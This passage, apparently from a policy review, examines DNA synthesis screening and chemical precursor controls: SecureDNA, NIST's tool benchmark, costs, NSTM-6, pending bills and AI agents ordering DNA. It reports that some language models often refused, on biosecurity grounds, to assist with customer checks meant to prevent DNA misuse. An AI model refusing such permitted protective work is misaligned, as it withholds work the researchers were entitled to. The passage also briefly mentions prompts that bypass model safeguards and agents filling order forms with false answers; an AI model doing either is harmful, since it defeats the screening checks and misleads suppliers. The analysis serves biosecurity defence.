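3. The supplier removes its own disguise, leaving M(w)ᵏ.
4. The database compares M(w)ᵏ with its own entries, which the keyservers have transformed with the same key.

The system hides the fragment from the keyservers and the key from the supplier. Only the order's length and any matches to controlled fragments are visible to the database. Each of the five keyservers holds a share of the key, and any three can process a request. The keyservers replace their shares every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the next change to steal the key.

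The supplier receives a decision to accept, alert or deny, with a signed record of the database version used. A researcher with permission to work on a controlled pathogen can attach an exemption token to an order, an electronic approval signed by the institution's biosafety officer. The order then goes through without a new investigation, and the system notifies the head of the lab, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

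Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. About 0.85% matched a controlled organism or a human virus. More than half of those matches came from unregulated viruses and needed at most an alert. Without exemptions, SecureDNA would have flagged 0.272% of the sequences for refusal. Thirty of these, about one in 5,000 of all sequences tested, were false alarms caused by virus strains or mutants missing from the main public database.

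The system missed none of the controlled sequences that the team identified in this sample. But most people ordering DNA have no reason to hide what it is, so the result is better evidence about false alarms in everyday use than about misses when someone tries to deceive the supplier. Another limitation is that SecureDNA's developers ran the test themselves.

### What counts as "of concern"

All three methods require someone to decide what belongs on the list. US guidance from 2023 starts with organisms and toxins that the government already regulates. A sequence is of concern if its closest match is to one of them, unless the same sequence also occurs in something unregulated. Suppliers can apply this rule, but as EBRC points out, many sequences unique to regulated organisms are harmless, and some hazardous sequences come from elsewhere.

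Bacterial DNA is especially hard to screen because dangerous and harmless bacteria share so many genes. Most of a dangerous bacterium's genes do ordinary work such as digesting food, repairing DNA and building cell walls. Suppliers usually exempt these "housekeeping" genes, but the screening guidance has never defined them. The term "virulence factor", meaning a gene involved in causing disease, is just as unclear. It can refer to a gene for a toxin that directly injures the patient, or to a metabolic gene whose loss weakens the bacterium, even though harmless bacteria have much the same gene.

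Mackelprang recommends flagging a bacterial or fungal gene only if experiments have shown that it directly causes or increases the ability to cause disease. A gene needed for growth would not be flagged just because removing it weakens the pathogen. This seems a sensible way to reduce pointless flags, though it leaves out genes that nobody has studied yet.

EBRC would like the definition to move from the organism to what the sequence does, and eventually to how it behaves in a particular cell and environment. That would help with AI-designed sequences that keep a dangerous function but no longer resemble the original. But the function of a new sequence is hard to predict, a problem Feldman and colleagues raise about content filters.

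A single shared list would make suppliers more consistent, but participants in EBRC's workshops could not agree on who should choose the entries, pay for the list and maintain it. They also disagreed about whether it should be public. An open list is easier to check and use, but publishing newly recognised threats could help people who intend harm. The Common Mechanism's basic list contains only regulated pathogens and toxins, while SecureDNA also includes viruses that scientists have described as potential causes of pandemics. One tool could therefore pass an order that the other flags, even when both are working correctly.

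### NIST's test of six tools

To find out how far the tools agree, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a test set with known answers. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) describe taking genes linked to disease from regulated bacteria and viruses, and keeping only fragments they could not find in the complete genomes of unregulated organisms. The harmless fragments came from five bacteria and five viruses that infect bacteria, none of them known to cause disease in people.

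The final set had 999 fragments, 499 of concern and 500 benign. NIST shuffled them, removed the labels and sent them to the developers of four tools: Aclid, the Common Mechanism, FAST-NA Scanner and UltraSEQ. NIST ran two others, SecureDNA and SeqScreen, itself. The published results identify the tools only by letter.

| Tool | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| B | 3.4% | 0.0% |
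| C | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| D | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| E | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% |

All six tools agreed with NIST on 923 fragments, or 92%. On each of the other 76, at least one tool either missed a fragment of concern (43 fragments) or flagged a benign one (33). The tools split four to two on only four fragments, and a majority vote matched NIST's answer every time. Two-thirds of the disagreements involved bacteria. The harmless lab strain of *E. coli* accounted for 17 of the 33 benign fragments flagged, which is why the enzyme gene in the example might have gone to a reviewer.

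Laird and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to differences in definitions and databases. Some developers treated a gene as housekeeping when it was listed in NIST's source as a virulence factor. Others had found the same sequence in an unregulated organism that NIST had not searched. The guidance also did not specify whether an exact match to a harmless organism meant matching its DNA or its protein. In such cases, a tool's "miss" may be a defensible reading of unclear rules.

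Developers can resolve some conflicts between their tools' results by talking to each other. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (2024) describes an earlier exercise in which four developers compared their results for three groups of controlled organisms and settled conflicts this way. NIST also tested a version of one tool from before its developer took part in this kind of exercise. That version misclassified 138 fragments that all six current tools classified correctly. It was already good at finding sequences of concern, so the improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms.

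The scores are high partly because the test was fairly easy. NIST chose clear examples because it wanted to set a minimum standard. Every fragment came from a natural genome, so the test contains no AI-redesigned sequences. The developers mostly ran their own tools, and a supplier may use the same software with different settings.

NIST proposed that a supplier should pass if it catches at least 95% of the sequences of concern and classifies at least 75% of the whole test correctly. The second requirement is quite lenient. With equal numbers of dangerous and benign fragments, a tool that catches exactly 95% can have a false alarm rate f as high as

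0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (1 − f) = 0.75, so f = 0.45.

A supplier could wrongly flag 45% of benign fragments and still pass the test. This makes sense for a test meant mainly to prevent misses, but passing is weak evidence that a company can handle the resulting workload. All six tools classified at least 97% of the test correctly, above the required 75%, but tool E only just met the other requirement, catching 95.2% of the sequences of concern.

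By June 2025, outside organisations were preparing to give suppliers this kind of test. Mackelprang cautions that it shows what a supplier can do when it knows it is being tested. Checking how suppliers handle routine orders requires test orders placed through the normal website under different customer profiles, and EBRC has been running such an exercise. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, calls NIST's benchmarks "maturing" and recommends building enforceable requirements on them.

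### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

As with experiment designs, dangerous orders are so rare that even a tool that does well on NIST's test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders, 10 of which are dangerous. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how many orders are really dangerous. The software misses 5% of the dangerous orders and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

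- True flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5.
- False flags: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000.
- Share of flags that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.095%, or about one in 1,050.

The results look much better in NIST's test because half of the fragments are of concern. With the same two error rates, about 99% of the flags in such a test would be correct.

Catching all 10 dangerous orders would raise the proportion of flags that are real only slightly, to about one in 1,000. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless orders, about one flag in 106 would be real. For half of the flags to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless order in 105,000.

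SecureDNA's false alarm rate of one in 5,000 would produce about 200 false flags per million orders, but this counts only alarms in which the software misidentified the sequence. A vaccine researcher who orders part of a controlled virus would trigger a correct match while posing no threat. At the rates in SecureDNA's test, a million sequences would produce about 2,720 recommended refusals, roughly 2,500 of them for correctly identified controlled sequences. Nearly all of those customers would presumably be legitimate. Better matching can't distinguish them from the rare customer who isn't, so somebody has to check the customer, either in advance, as exemption tokens allow, or after a flag.

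### What it costs to review the flags

Published flag rates vary with the tool and with what a supplier counts as a flag. Laird and colleagues put the usual share at under 5% of sequences ordered. A 5% rate would mean 50,000 reviews per million orders, compared with 2,720 at SecureDNA's refusal rate. This gap does not measure how much better SecureDNA is, because 5% is an upper limit for general practice and SecureDNA's rate covers only its narrowest category.

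Having people review orders costs much more than screening them with software. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates for gene-length orders of £0.10 per order for sequence screening and £0.95 for customer checks, rising to £0.53 and £73 for orders that the software flags. At £73 each, the 10,000 false flags in the invented example would cost about £730,000 to investigate. Some DNA suppliers interviewed for *Screening State of Play* (2024) named reviewers' time as their largest screening cost. Several passed at least part of the expense on to customers, and many thought it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous.

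Acelas and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this work. They gave five models and two human experts 41 profiles of researchers, each with an imaginary order for a sequence of concern. The models and experts had to confirm each researcher's employer, the type of institution and the owner of the email domain, check sanctions lists and find relevant past research. A manual check took an average of 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, a check took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, including a person's review of the model's findings. At those rates, checking 10,000 flags would take 2,600 hours manually and about 420 hours with the model. Both costs cover only the work up to the first decision and leave out any correspondence with the customer, which helps explain why they are so far below £73.

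The model was right 90.2% of the time and the two human experts 89.0%, too small a difference to mean much with 41 profiles. The experts had co-written the study and were not professional reviewers. All the profiles were of people with public research records, but real customers also include students, technicians and staff at secretive start-ups, who would take longer to check by either method.

The models did less well when the profile was designed to deceive them. In one such case, all ten combinations of model and search tools detected most of the warning signs, but eight still accepted a fabricated institution as genuine. Acelas and colleagues want people to keep deciding whether to ship an order, ask for more information or refuse. They had to exclude several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these often refused, on biosecurity grounds, to help with checks meant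 to prevent the misuse of DNA.

Whether screening is worth the money depends mostly on how likely an attack is. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and expect roughly similar results in the United States. The costs are fairly easy to estimate from staff time and order volumes, but estimating the benefits requires a guess about how often screening would prevent a very rare and very destructive event.

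## Rules for DNA suppliers, customers and benchtop machines

A supplier that pays someone to investigate flagged orders is at a competitive disadvantage to one that doesn't investigate them. For most of the past two decades, American suppliers could choose whether to do so. In November 2026 the US government adopted a policy that includes outside testing and penalties, but it applies only to buyers who take federal research money.

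### From voluntary advice to a condition of funding

According to Epstein and colleagues, the government first issued screening guidance in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", which the industry then turned into its own standards. The guidance addressed companies that sold double-stranded DNA. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in October 2023 because laboratories could by then convert one kind of genetic material into another, such as RNA into DNA, so it made little sense to treat one kind more carefully than the rest. Benchtop synthesizers were also becoming common (Federal Register, 2023).

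The 2023 version advised many more people. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary by the HHS office responsible for the guidance, says that suppliers and resellers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and that everyone involved should keep records of transfers. Makers of benchtop machines should identify such sequences before the machines make them. A scientist who gives the DNA to a colleague or resells a machine should also consider whether the recipient has a legitimate use for it. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that "Adherence is voluntary."

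The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy added a financial incentive in April 2024. Its framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed certain screening rules. A company could show that it followed them by posting a statement on its website or by sending one to the customer and the funding agency. Companies chose their own screening software. The framework also covered research in other countries that US agencies paid for, as the Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins notes.

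The framework did not last long. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, its first stage was to begin on April 26, 2025, and cover sequences of 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) or more. A stricter second stage would lower the threshold to 50 on October 13, 2026. Nine days after the first date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months after that deadline, when the date for the second stage had also passed. By then, suppliers had spent a year and a half under rules that the government had said it would change.

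### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. NTI and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, describe what it requires. Once the policy is in full force, an order from a university lab with a federal grant should go like this:

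1. The university chooses a company from a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", which HHS keeps in coordination with the Department of Agriculture. This duty applies to everyone who receives federal life sciences funding, including subrecipients, who get their share through another organisation.
2. The supplier carries out a know-your-customer check, which means confirming who the customer is and whether the purchase has a legitimate purpose.
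3. If the order is 50 nucleotides or longer, the supplier submits it to a screener that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified.
4. The screener looks for sequences of concern, using a list and an algorithm that NIST maintains. It reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
5. The supplier reports any concerns that it can't resolve.
6. The supplier keeps the screening records, and records of its dealings with the customer, for at least eight years.

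Companies can meet these requirements individually or jointly, so a small supplier doesn't have to write its own software. NIST will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers, testing them the way an adversary would.

A single official list should remove many of the disagreements that NIST found between screening tools. It also settles, at least for federally funded work, who chooses the entries. But an omission from the official list could affect every verified screener at once, whereas when tools differ, one sometimes catches what another misses.

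If every match to a controlled sequence counts as a flag, the reporting rule could require suppliers to file a lot of reports. Nearly all would concern legitimate buyers, and the FBI would struggle to find a real threat among them. NIST is to standardise the timelines and procedures for reporting, and the number of reports will depend largely on whether it lets suppliers clear obviously legitimate orders first.

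The policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have reason to control purchasing centrally instead of trusting each lab to consult the list.

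Most of this system does not exist yet. The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. NIST has to write the standards and verify a screener against them before suppliers can use it. Grantees also need enough listed suppliers to buy from by the time the purchasing rule applies.

### What a supplier asks about its customer

Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* divides the customer check expected under the government's 2024 framework into two parts. The person placing the order had to be affiliated with a legitimate institution, have a legitimate need for the DNA and raise no "red flags". The institution needed proper legal standing and either a life sciences purpose or another relevant use for synthetic DNA. The supplier also had to ask whether the customer was the end user and, if not, assess the legitimacy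 of whoever would receive the material.

Under that framework, the supplier had to make this full assessment only when the software found a sequence of concern or the customer was buying a benchtop machine. The new policy lists customer verification as a separate requirement. NIST will have to specify in its standards how thoroughly a supplier must check a customer who orders a harmless enzyme gene. Extensive checks on every buyer would be expensive.

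Affiliation is easy to check, but the check works better for some honest customers than for others. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) reports that in Acelas and colleagues' study of customer checks, the checks on email domains missed noticeably more warning signs for Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. Giving the models access to specialist databases also made them worse at finding a customer's past work, because they ran fewer web searches and missed patents and news articles. A supplier that treated a university email address as proof of legitimacy, or the lack of one as proof of illegitimacy, would make many mistakes, both in accepting customers and in rejecting them.

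### Benchtop machines that refuse a job

A benchtop synthesizer takes a sequence from a computer and makes the DNA on the spot, so no supplier receives an order to screen. ASPR's definition also includes floor-standing machines if the seller intends them for individual researchers or an institution's shared facility. In an autonomous lab, the software that designs an experiment could send the sequence straight to such a machine, and the robots could be using the DNA before anyone outside the lab knew about it.

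Under the 2024 framework, manufacturers were to build screening into their machines as a required step before synthesis, to a standard comparable with that of DNA suppliers. NTI explains that NSTM-6 goes further by requiring the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The software sends the sequence to the screener for checking, and the machine does not start if permission is refused or no answer arrives.

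This rule resembles the safety kernel that *Safe-SDL* proposes, but the lab writes the kernel's rules, while a screener that NIST has tested makes the decision about DNA. The screener still applies when a user has used prompts to bypass the AI model's safeguards, or when a lab manager would prefer not to know whether a sequence is dangerous. For a lab that makes its own DNA, the screener may be the only check on the sequence that neither the lab nor the model's developer controls.

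The rule allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some companies will want this because they don't like sending unpublished designs off site. Privacy methods such as SecureDNA's might reduce the need for the exception.

The screener learns from each job's authorisation what the machine is about to make, but little about who wants it. The 2024 framework dealt with users when the machine was sold. The manufacturer had to verify the buyer, confirm that the buyer's institution would cooperate in keeping other people off the machine, and track its transfer to any new owner. That suits a university department with one machine and thirty known users, but works much less well for a cloud lab, where the sequences come from remote clients who never touch the equipment.

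Machines already in use are a bigger problem. The policy covers only newly made equipment, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in comments reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of coverage in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require it. The 2024 framework partly addressed the problem with an instruction to manufacturers to sell a machine's proprietary reagents only to legitimate customers, even if the customer had bought the machine before the rules existed. This gives the manufacturer some control over who can keep an older machine running, but not over what that person makes with it.

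### Who the policy leaves out

The most obvious gap is that a company, a foundation-funded laboratory or an individual who takes no federal research funding can still buy from any supplier. Executive Order 14292 had aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which includes an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Under NSTM-6, agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for doing so.

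Because of this gap, an AI developer or drug company that pays for its own autonomous lab would have no obligations under the policy unless it also took federal life sciences funding. The DNA it buys might still be screened, because a supplier with many university customers may find it simpler to screen all orders. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen orders.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also quoted by 王, welcomes the policy and hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. He finds some of its key wording vague and thinks a determined buyer could exploit the minimum length. He also expects it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

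Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but worries that NIST has to do a lot in a short time without knowing whether the money will arrive. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". This seems the most serious of the practical objections, because every other part of the policy depends on NIST. If NIST verifies screeners late, suppliers can't qualify and grantees have nobody to buy from. The government would then have to delay the purchasing rule or hold up a lot of ordinary biology.

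Gronvall's broader criticism is that synthesis is only one way to obtain or alter DNA. Scientists can modify genetic material without ordering any DNA, which is a reason not to treat an approved order as proof that a lab is safe. She still considers screening necessary, but wants more spent on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic.

The policy rests on executive authority, so a later administration could rewrite it, as this one rewrote the 2024 framework. The policy calls for a review at least every four years.

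### The bills in Congress

Only legislation could cover the whole American market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for it in an open letter on June 3, 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the letter. The signatories, listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make DNA.

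The DNA makers that already screen have a reason to ask for regulation of their own product, because they would no longer have to compete with firms that save money by skipping screening. The AI companies have an interest too, because screening offers some protection when a model's safeguards fail, and the DNA industry would do most of the work.

The main Senate bill is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on January 29, 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for any company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. The rules would apply regardless of how the buyer is funded. Suppliers would have to screen for listed sequences, verify customers' identity and legitimacy, and have a way to compare suspicious orders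 among suppliers without exposing customers' data.

The bill also provides for audits and for adversarial tests at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem and could then lose its approved status. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. To limit the burden on honest customers, suppliers could offer universities and other established institutions a faster review, and Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years. Senator Cotton's office lists several companies that endorse the bill, including Ginkgo Bioworks and the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

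S. 3741 addresses the complaint about private buyers but does less about the others. It covers resellers of benchtop machines, so it would reach some second-hand sales, but it doesn't require anyone to modify or withdraw a machine that stays with its current owner. It assigns NIST more testing and research but authorises no money for that work. A company that sold only to foreign customers would not meet its definition of a covered supplier.

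In the House, H.R. 10197 would, according to its official title, "improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce". NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers. Commerce would write the rules, and NIST would test screeners, including on sequences designed by AI.

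Neither bill has made much progress. S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since and only one cosponsor. H.R. 10197 was introduced on August 31 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) shows no hearings or amendments. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress.

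A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has advanced further. The House passed it in July and it moved to the Senate, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. It would direct NIST to research the accuracy and reliability of screening and to support better technical standards, but it would not require anyone to screen. The version introduced in the House set aside $5 million a year for this from 2026 to 2030, according to Congress.wiki. That would partly meet Endy's objection, although the money came out of NIST's existing authorisation and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

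### Rules in other countries

Britain relies on voluntary screening guidance, roughly as the United States did in 2023. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the British science and technology department (DSIT), sets "baseline expectations" for everyone who provides, uses or transfers synthetic DNA and RNA in the UK, and for benchtop equipment. By January 2026 the government had said it would consider making screening mandatory, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group.

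The European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, as ARI also reports. Unlike NSTM-6, a European law could bind suppliers whoever pays for the research. But the European Parliament and member governments must agree on the text before it becomes law. New Zealand has its own initiative, which Hopkins compares with those of Britain and the EU.

American rules may influence suppliers in countries without matching laws. Hopkins argues that conditions for selling to the American market could lead foreign companies to adopt screening for commercial reasons. This is plausible for a large exporter, since running one process for all customers is easier than running two, but much less plausible for a company that sells only in its own region. NSTM-6 offers a weaker incentive than S. 3741 would, because a foreign supplier can ignore it and still sell to private American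 buyers.

Many suppliers seem to fall outside all of these rules. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of the industry by IBBIS, which maintains the Common Mechanism. Of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it, and a count of companies doesn't show how much DNA each one sells. Even so, screening seems unlikely to be close to universal.

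Zakaria and colleagues attribute much of the gap to neglect, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Governments there have often not considered the subject, and suppliers may lack both a legal duty to screen and the systems to do it. If that is right, free software and technical help could improve screening considerably before any treaty does.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Another target is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a malicious buyer shouldn't be able to work out easily which suppliers are lax. The American list of approved suppliers makes this harder, because grantees need a public list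 to know where they may shop, but any public list also reveals which suppliers are not on it. Covering the whole market, as the Senate bill would within the United States, would largely remove this conflict.

### When an AI agent places the order

All of these texts assume that the buyer of the DNA is easy to identify. It is less clear who the buyer is when a scientist asks an AI agent to improve an enzyme, the agent designs variants and books an experiment at a cloud lab, and the cloud lab orders the genes from a supplier.

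The supplier's customer is the cloud lab. Center for Health Security explains that, under the 2024 framework, a cloud lab counted as a customer unless it made and distributed DNA "as a transactional service". The supplier would verify the lab and, if the order contained a sequence of concern, ask whether the lab was the end user. If the genes stayed in the building and only data went back to the scientist, the lab could honestly answer yes, because the question was about who would receive the material. The supplier might therefore never learn who wanted the result.

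If the cloud lab makes the genes itself, it may not have counted as a supplier under that wording either, because it sells experiments, not DNA. NSTM-6 helps with labs that have newly made benchtop machines, because the machine needs authorisation for each job. But approval of the sequence doesn't mean anyone has checked the remote client.

The Center for Health Security's *For Customers* describes customers under the 2024 framework as "individuals or entities", and the supplier had to verify both the individual who placed a flagged order and their institution. An AI agent has no employer or legal standing for a supplier to check. S. 3741 requires suppliers to verify "customers" but does not define the word, and it does not mention AI agents or cloud labs. Commerce would have to address both when it wrote the rules.

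The simplest reading is that the agent is a tool and the customer is whoever holds the account. NSTM-6 supports this reading for federally funded work, because its duties fall on the people and organisations that receive the money. If a university's agent bought DNA from an unlisted company, the university could hardly blame the software. The position is less clear when the agent buys an experiment from a cloud lab, because the university pays for data and the lab buys the DNA. Whether the purchasing rule applies may then depend on whether the lab counts as a subrecipient of the grant or as an ordinary vendor.

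Treating the account holder as the customer works well when a person has read the order before it goes out, but less well when the agent chose the sequence. A reviewer who asks why the customer needs a particular gene assumes that the customer knows. The scientist in the example may know only that the project is about a better enzyme, while the agent can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. The agent can also fill in the box for declaring whether an order contains a sequence of concern. The false tip to the Philadelphia police suggests that an order form could contain a false answer even when the scientist is honest.

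A cloud lab could close much of this gap by contract, without waiting for a regulator. It could refuse orders from any agent that isn't linked to a verified person, require that person to approve each DNA sequence, and send that person's name to the supplier or screener with the order. These checks would reduce some of the speed that makes agents attractive. The lab could limit the delay by requiring personal approval only for flagged sequences, but it would then rely on the screening software to select which orders a human sees.

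## Controls on chemicals and their precursors

An autonomous lab usually buys solvents, acids, salts and catalysts much more often than DNA. The Chemical Weapons Convention and a 1988 United Nations convention against the illegal drug trade shape the controls on these purchases. Both treaties cover precursors, which are chemicals that can be used to make controlled ones. The treaties bind governments, which pass the laws that labs must follow, so the rules for a purchase vary by country.

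### What the Chemical Weapons Convention bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and nearly every country has joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply. An annex to the Convention lists chemicals in three groups called schedules. A chemical is scheduled if it is listed in this annex or a similar legal list, either individually or as part of a family.

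| Schedule | What it contains | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past weapons and their close precursors, with little or no peaceful use | A country may hold one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry makes in modest amounts | Yearly declarations, inspections, and no trade with countries outside the Convention |
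| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, some of them former weapons | Yearly declarations from sites that make more than 30 tonnes, and inspections of the larger ones |

A company that handles more than a set amount of a scheduled chemical reports it to a national authority, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites. They compare the plant and its records with the declaration, look for signs that the site has made anything from Schedule 1, and can take samples.

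The schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly identify chemicals for inspectors to check, and they are not a list of banned chemicals. The OPCW's text of the treaty describes the listed precursors as those "identified for the application of verification measures". The ban is much wider. Article II, in the copy that NTI hosts, defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Those purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, and the types and quantities of chemicals must fit them. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, an unlisted chemical becomes a weapon if somebody makes it to poison people, while a Schedule 1 chemical in a hospital research project may be legal.

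NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, notes that the definition combines a test of intent with an objective test. Because of the objective test, claiming a peaceful purpose is not enough. A laboratory that says it is studying pesticides would struggle to explain a stock of toxic material hundreds of times larger than its experiments could use.

The objective test could become more important when software chooses the experiments. If a model designs a toxic product while pursuing some other goal, it may be hard to show that any person intended it. An investigator could still check whether the chemicals in the building fit the lab's stated work.

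According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, governments that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must ensure that people develop, produce, transfer and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. They do this mostly through criminal law and licensing. The ban on non-peaceful work with these chemicals therefore applies to a small autonomous lab as much as to a chemical factory, but international inspections mostly don't cover the lab, because the reporting thresholds are set for industrial plants. Schedule 1 chemicals are the main exception, since many countries require permission even for research with them.

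### The 1988 drug convention

The United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances relies much more on lists. Article 12 covers chemicals that traffickers often use and divides them between two tables. Table I contains mostly chemicals that become part of the drug itself, while Table II contains mostly solvents, acids and other reagents with very large legitimate markets.

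Governments must monitor the manufacture and trade of chemicals in both tables and have a way to spot suspicious international transactions. For Table I chemicals, the exporting country must also notify the importing country before a shipment leaves, if the importing country has asked for advance notice. The notice includes the names of the exporter, the importer and the chemical, the quantity, the expected point of entry and the dispatch date. The importing government can then check that the buyer exists and plausibly needs that amount.

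The International Narcotics Control Board, a group of 13 independent experts with a secretariat in Vienna, runs the online system through which governments exchange these notices. It also collects yearly figures on seizures and legal trade, and assesses chemicals that governments or the Board itself propose for the tables. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of UN member states, votes on changes to the tables. Unlike the OPCW, the Board does not routinely inspect factories, so it depends on what governments report.

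The treaty makes it a crime to supply materials to someone you know will use them to make illegal drugs, even if the materials are in neither table. But the licences and export notices cover only chemicals in the tables, and updating a table takes time. To narrow the gap, the Board keeps a watch list of chemicals outside the tables and encourages companies to voluntarily report suspicious orders for them.

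### Buying a listed chemical lawfully

Suppose a university laboratory in the European Union needs a drug precursor to study a medicine. The chemical is in the strictest category of the EU's 2004 regulation on drug precursors, which applies the UN treaty to sales within the bloc.

The university first needs a licence to possess the chemical. The national authority considers the applicant's competence and integrity, and can refuse the licence if it has reason to doubt them. The supplier also needs a licence, must appoint an officer responsible for the trade, and can sell chemicals in this category only to licence holders.

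To buy the chemical, the university signs a customer declaration stating how it will use it. The supplier checks the declaration, ships the bottle with the correct label, and keeps for at least three years documents showing the substance, the quantity and the parties. If something about the order, such as an unusual quantity or a use that makes no sense, suggests that the chemical might end up in illegal drug production, the supplier must notify the authorities immediately.

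Most of a lab's purchases involve nothing like this. Within the EU, a university can buy a common solvent in the regulation's least strict category without a licence or a declaration. The authorities could hardly investigate every laboratory that uses it.

### Where automatic reordering enters

Stock-control software can place an order whenever a bottle runs low. In an autonomous lab, the same system may also order whatever the model needs for its next experiments. It would place these orders after the university has its licence and before the supplier decides whether to ship, the stage at which a person normally writes down what the chemical is for.

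European rules let a regular customer for some less strictly controlled chemicals sign one declaration covering up to a year of purchases. This works well for a factory that makes the same paint every month. But an autonomous lab may change its experiments every week, so a declaration that was accurate in January could be wrong by June even if nobody lied, and the supplier would still see a familiar customer with valid paperwork.

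Suspicious-order checks have a similar problem. A supplier judges an order partly by comparing it with the customer's past purchases and known business. But a lab whose model searches thousands of recipes might suddenly order a large amount of a chemical it has never used, for purely scientific reasons. If the supplier reports all such orders, many reports will be false alarms, and if it learns to ignore them, the check loses most of its value.

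The simplest remedy is to exclude listed chemicals from automatic reordering. The software could prepare the order and attach the experiment that requires the chemical, and a named person would approve both. This would take the lab little time, because most of what it buys is not on any list. In the GPT-5 experiment, Ginkgo's staff already decided whether to buy the ingredients the model suggested.

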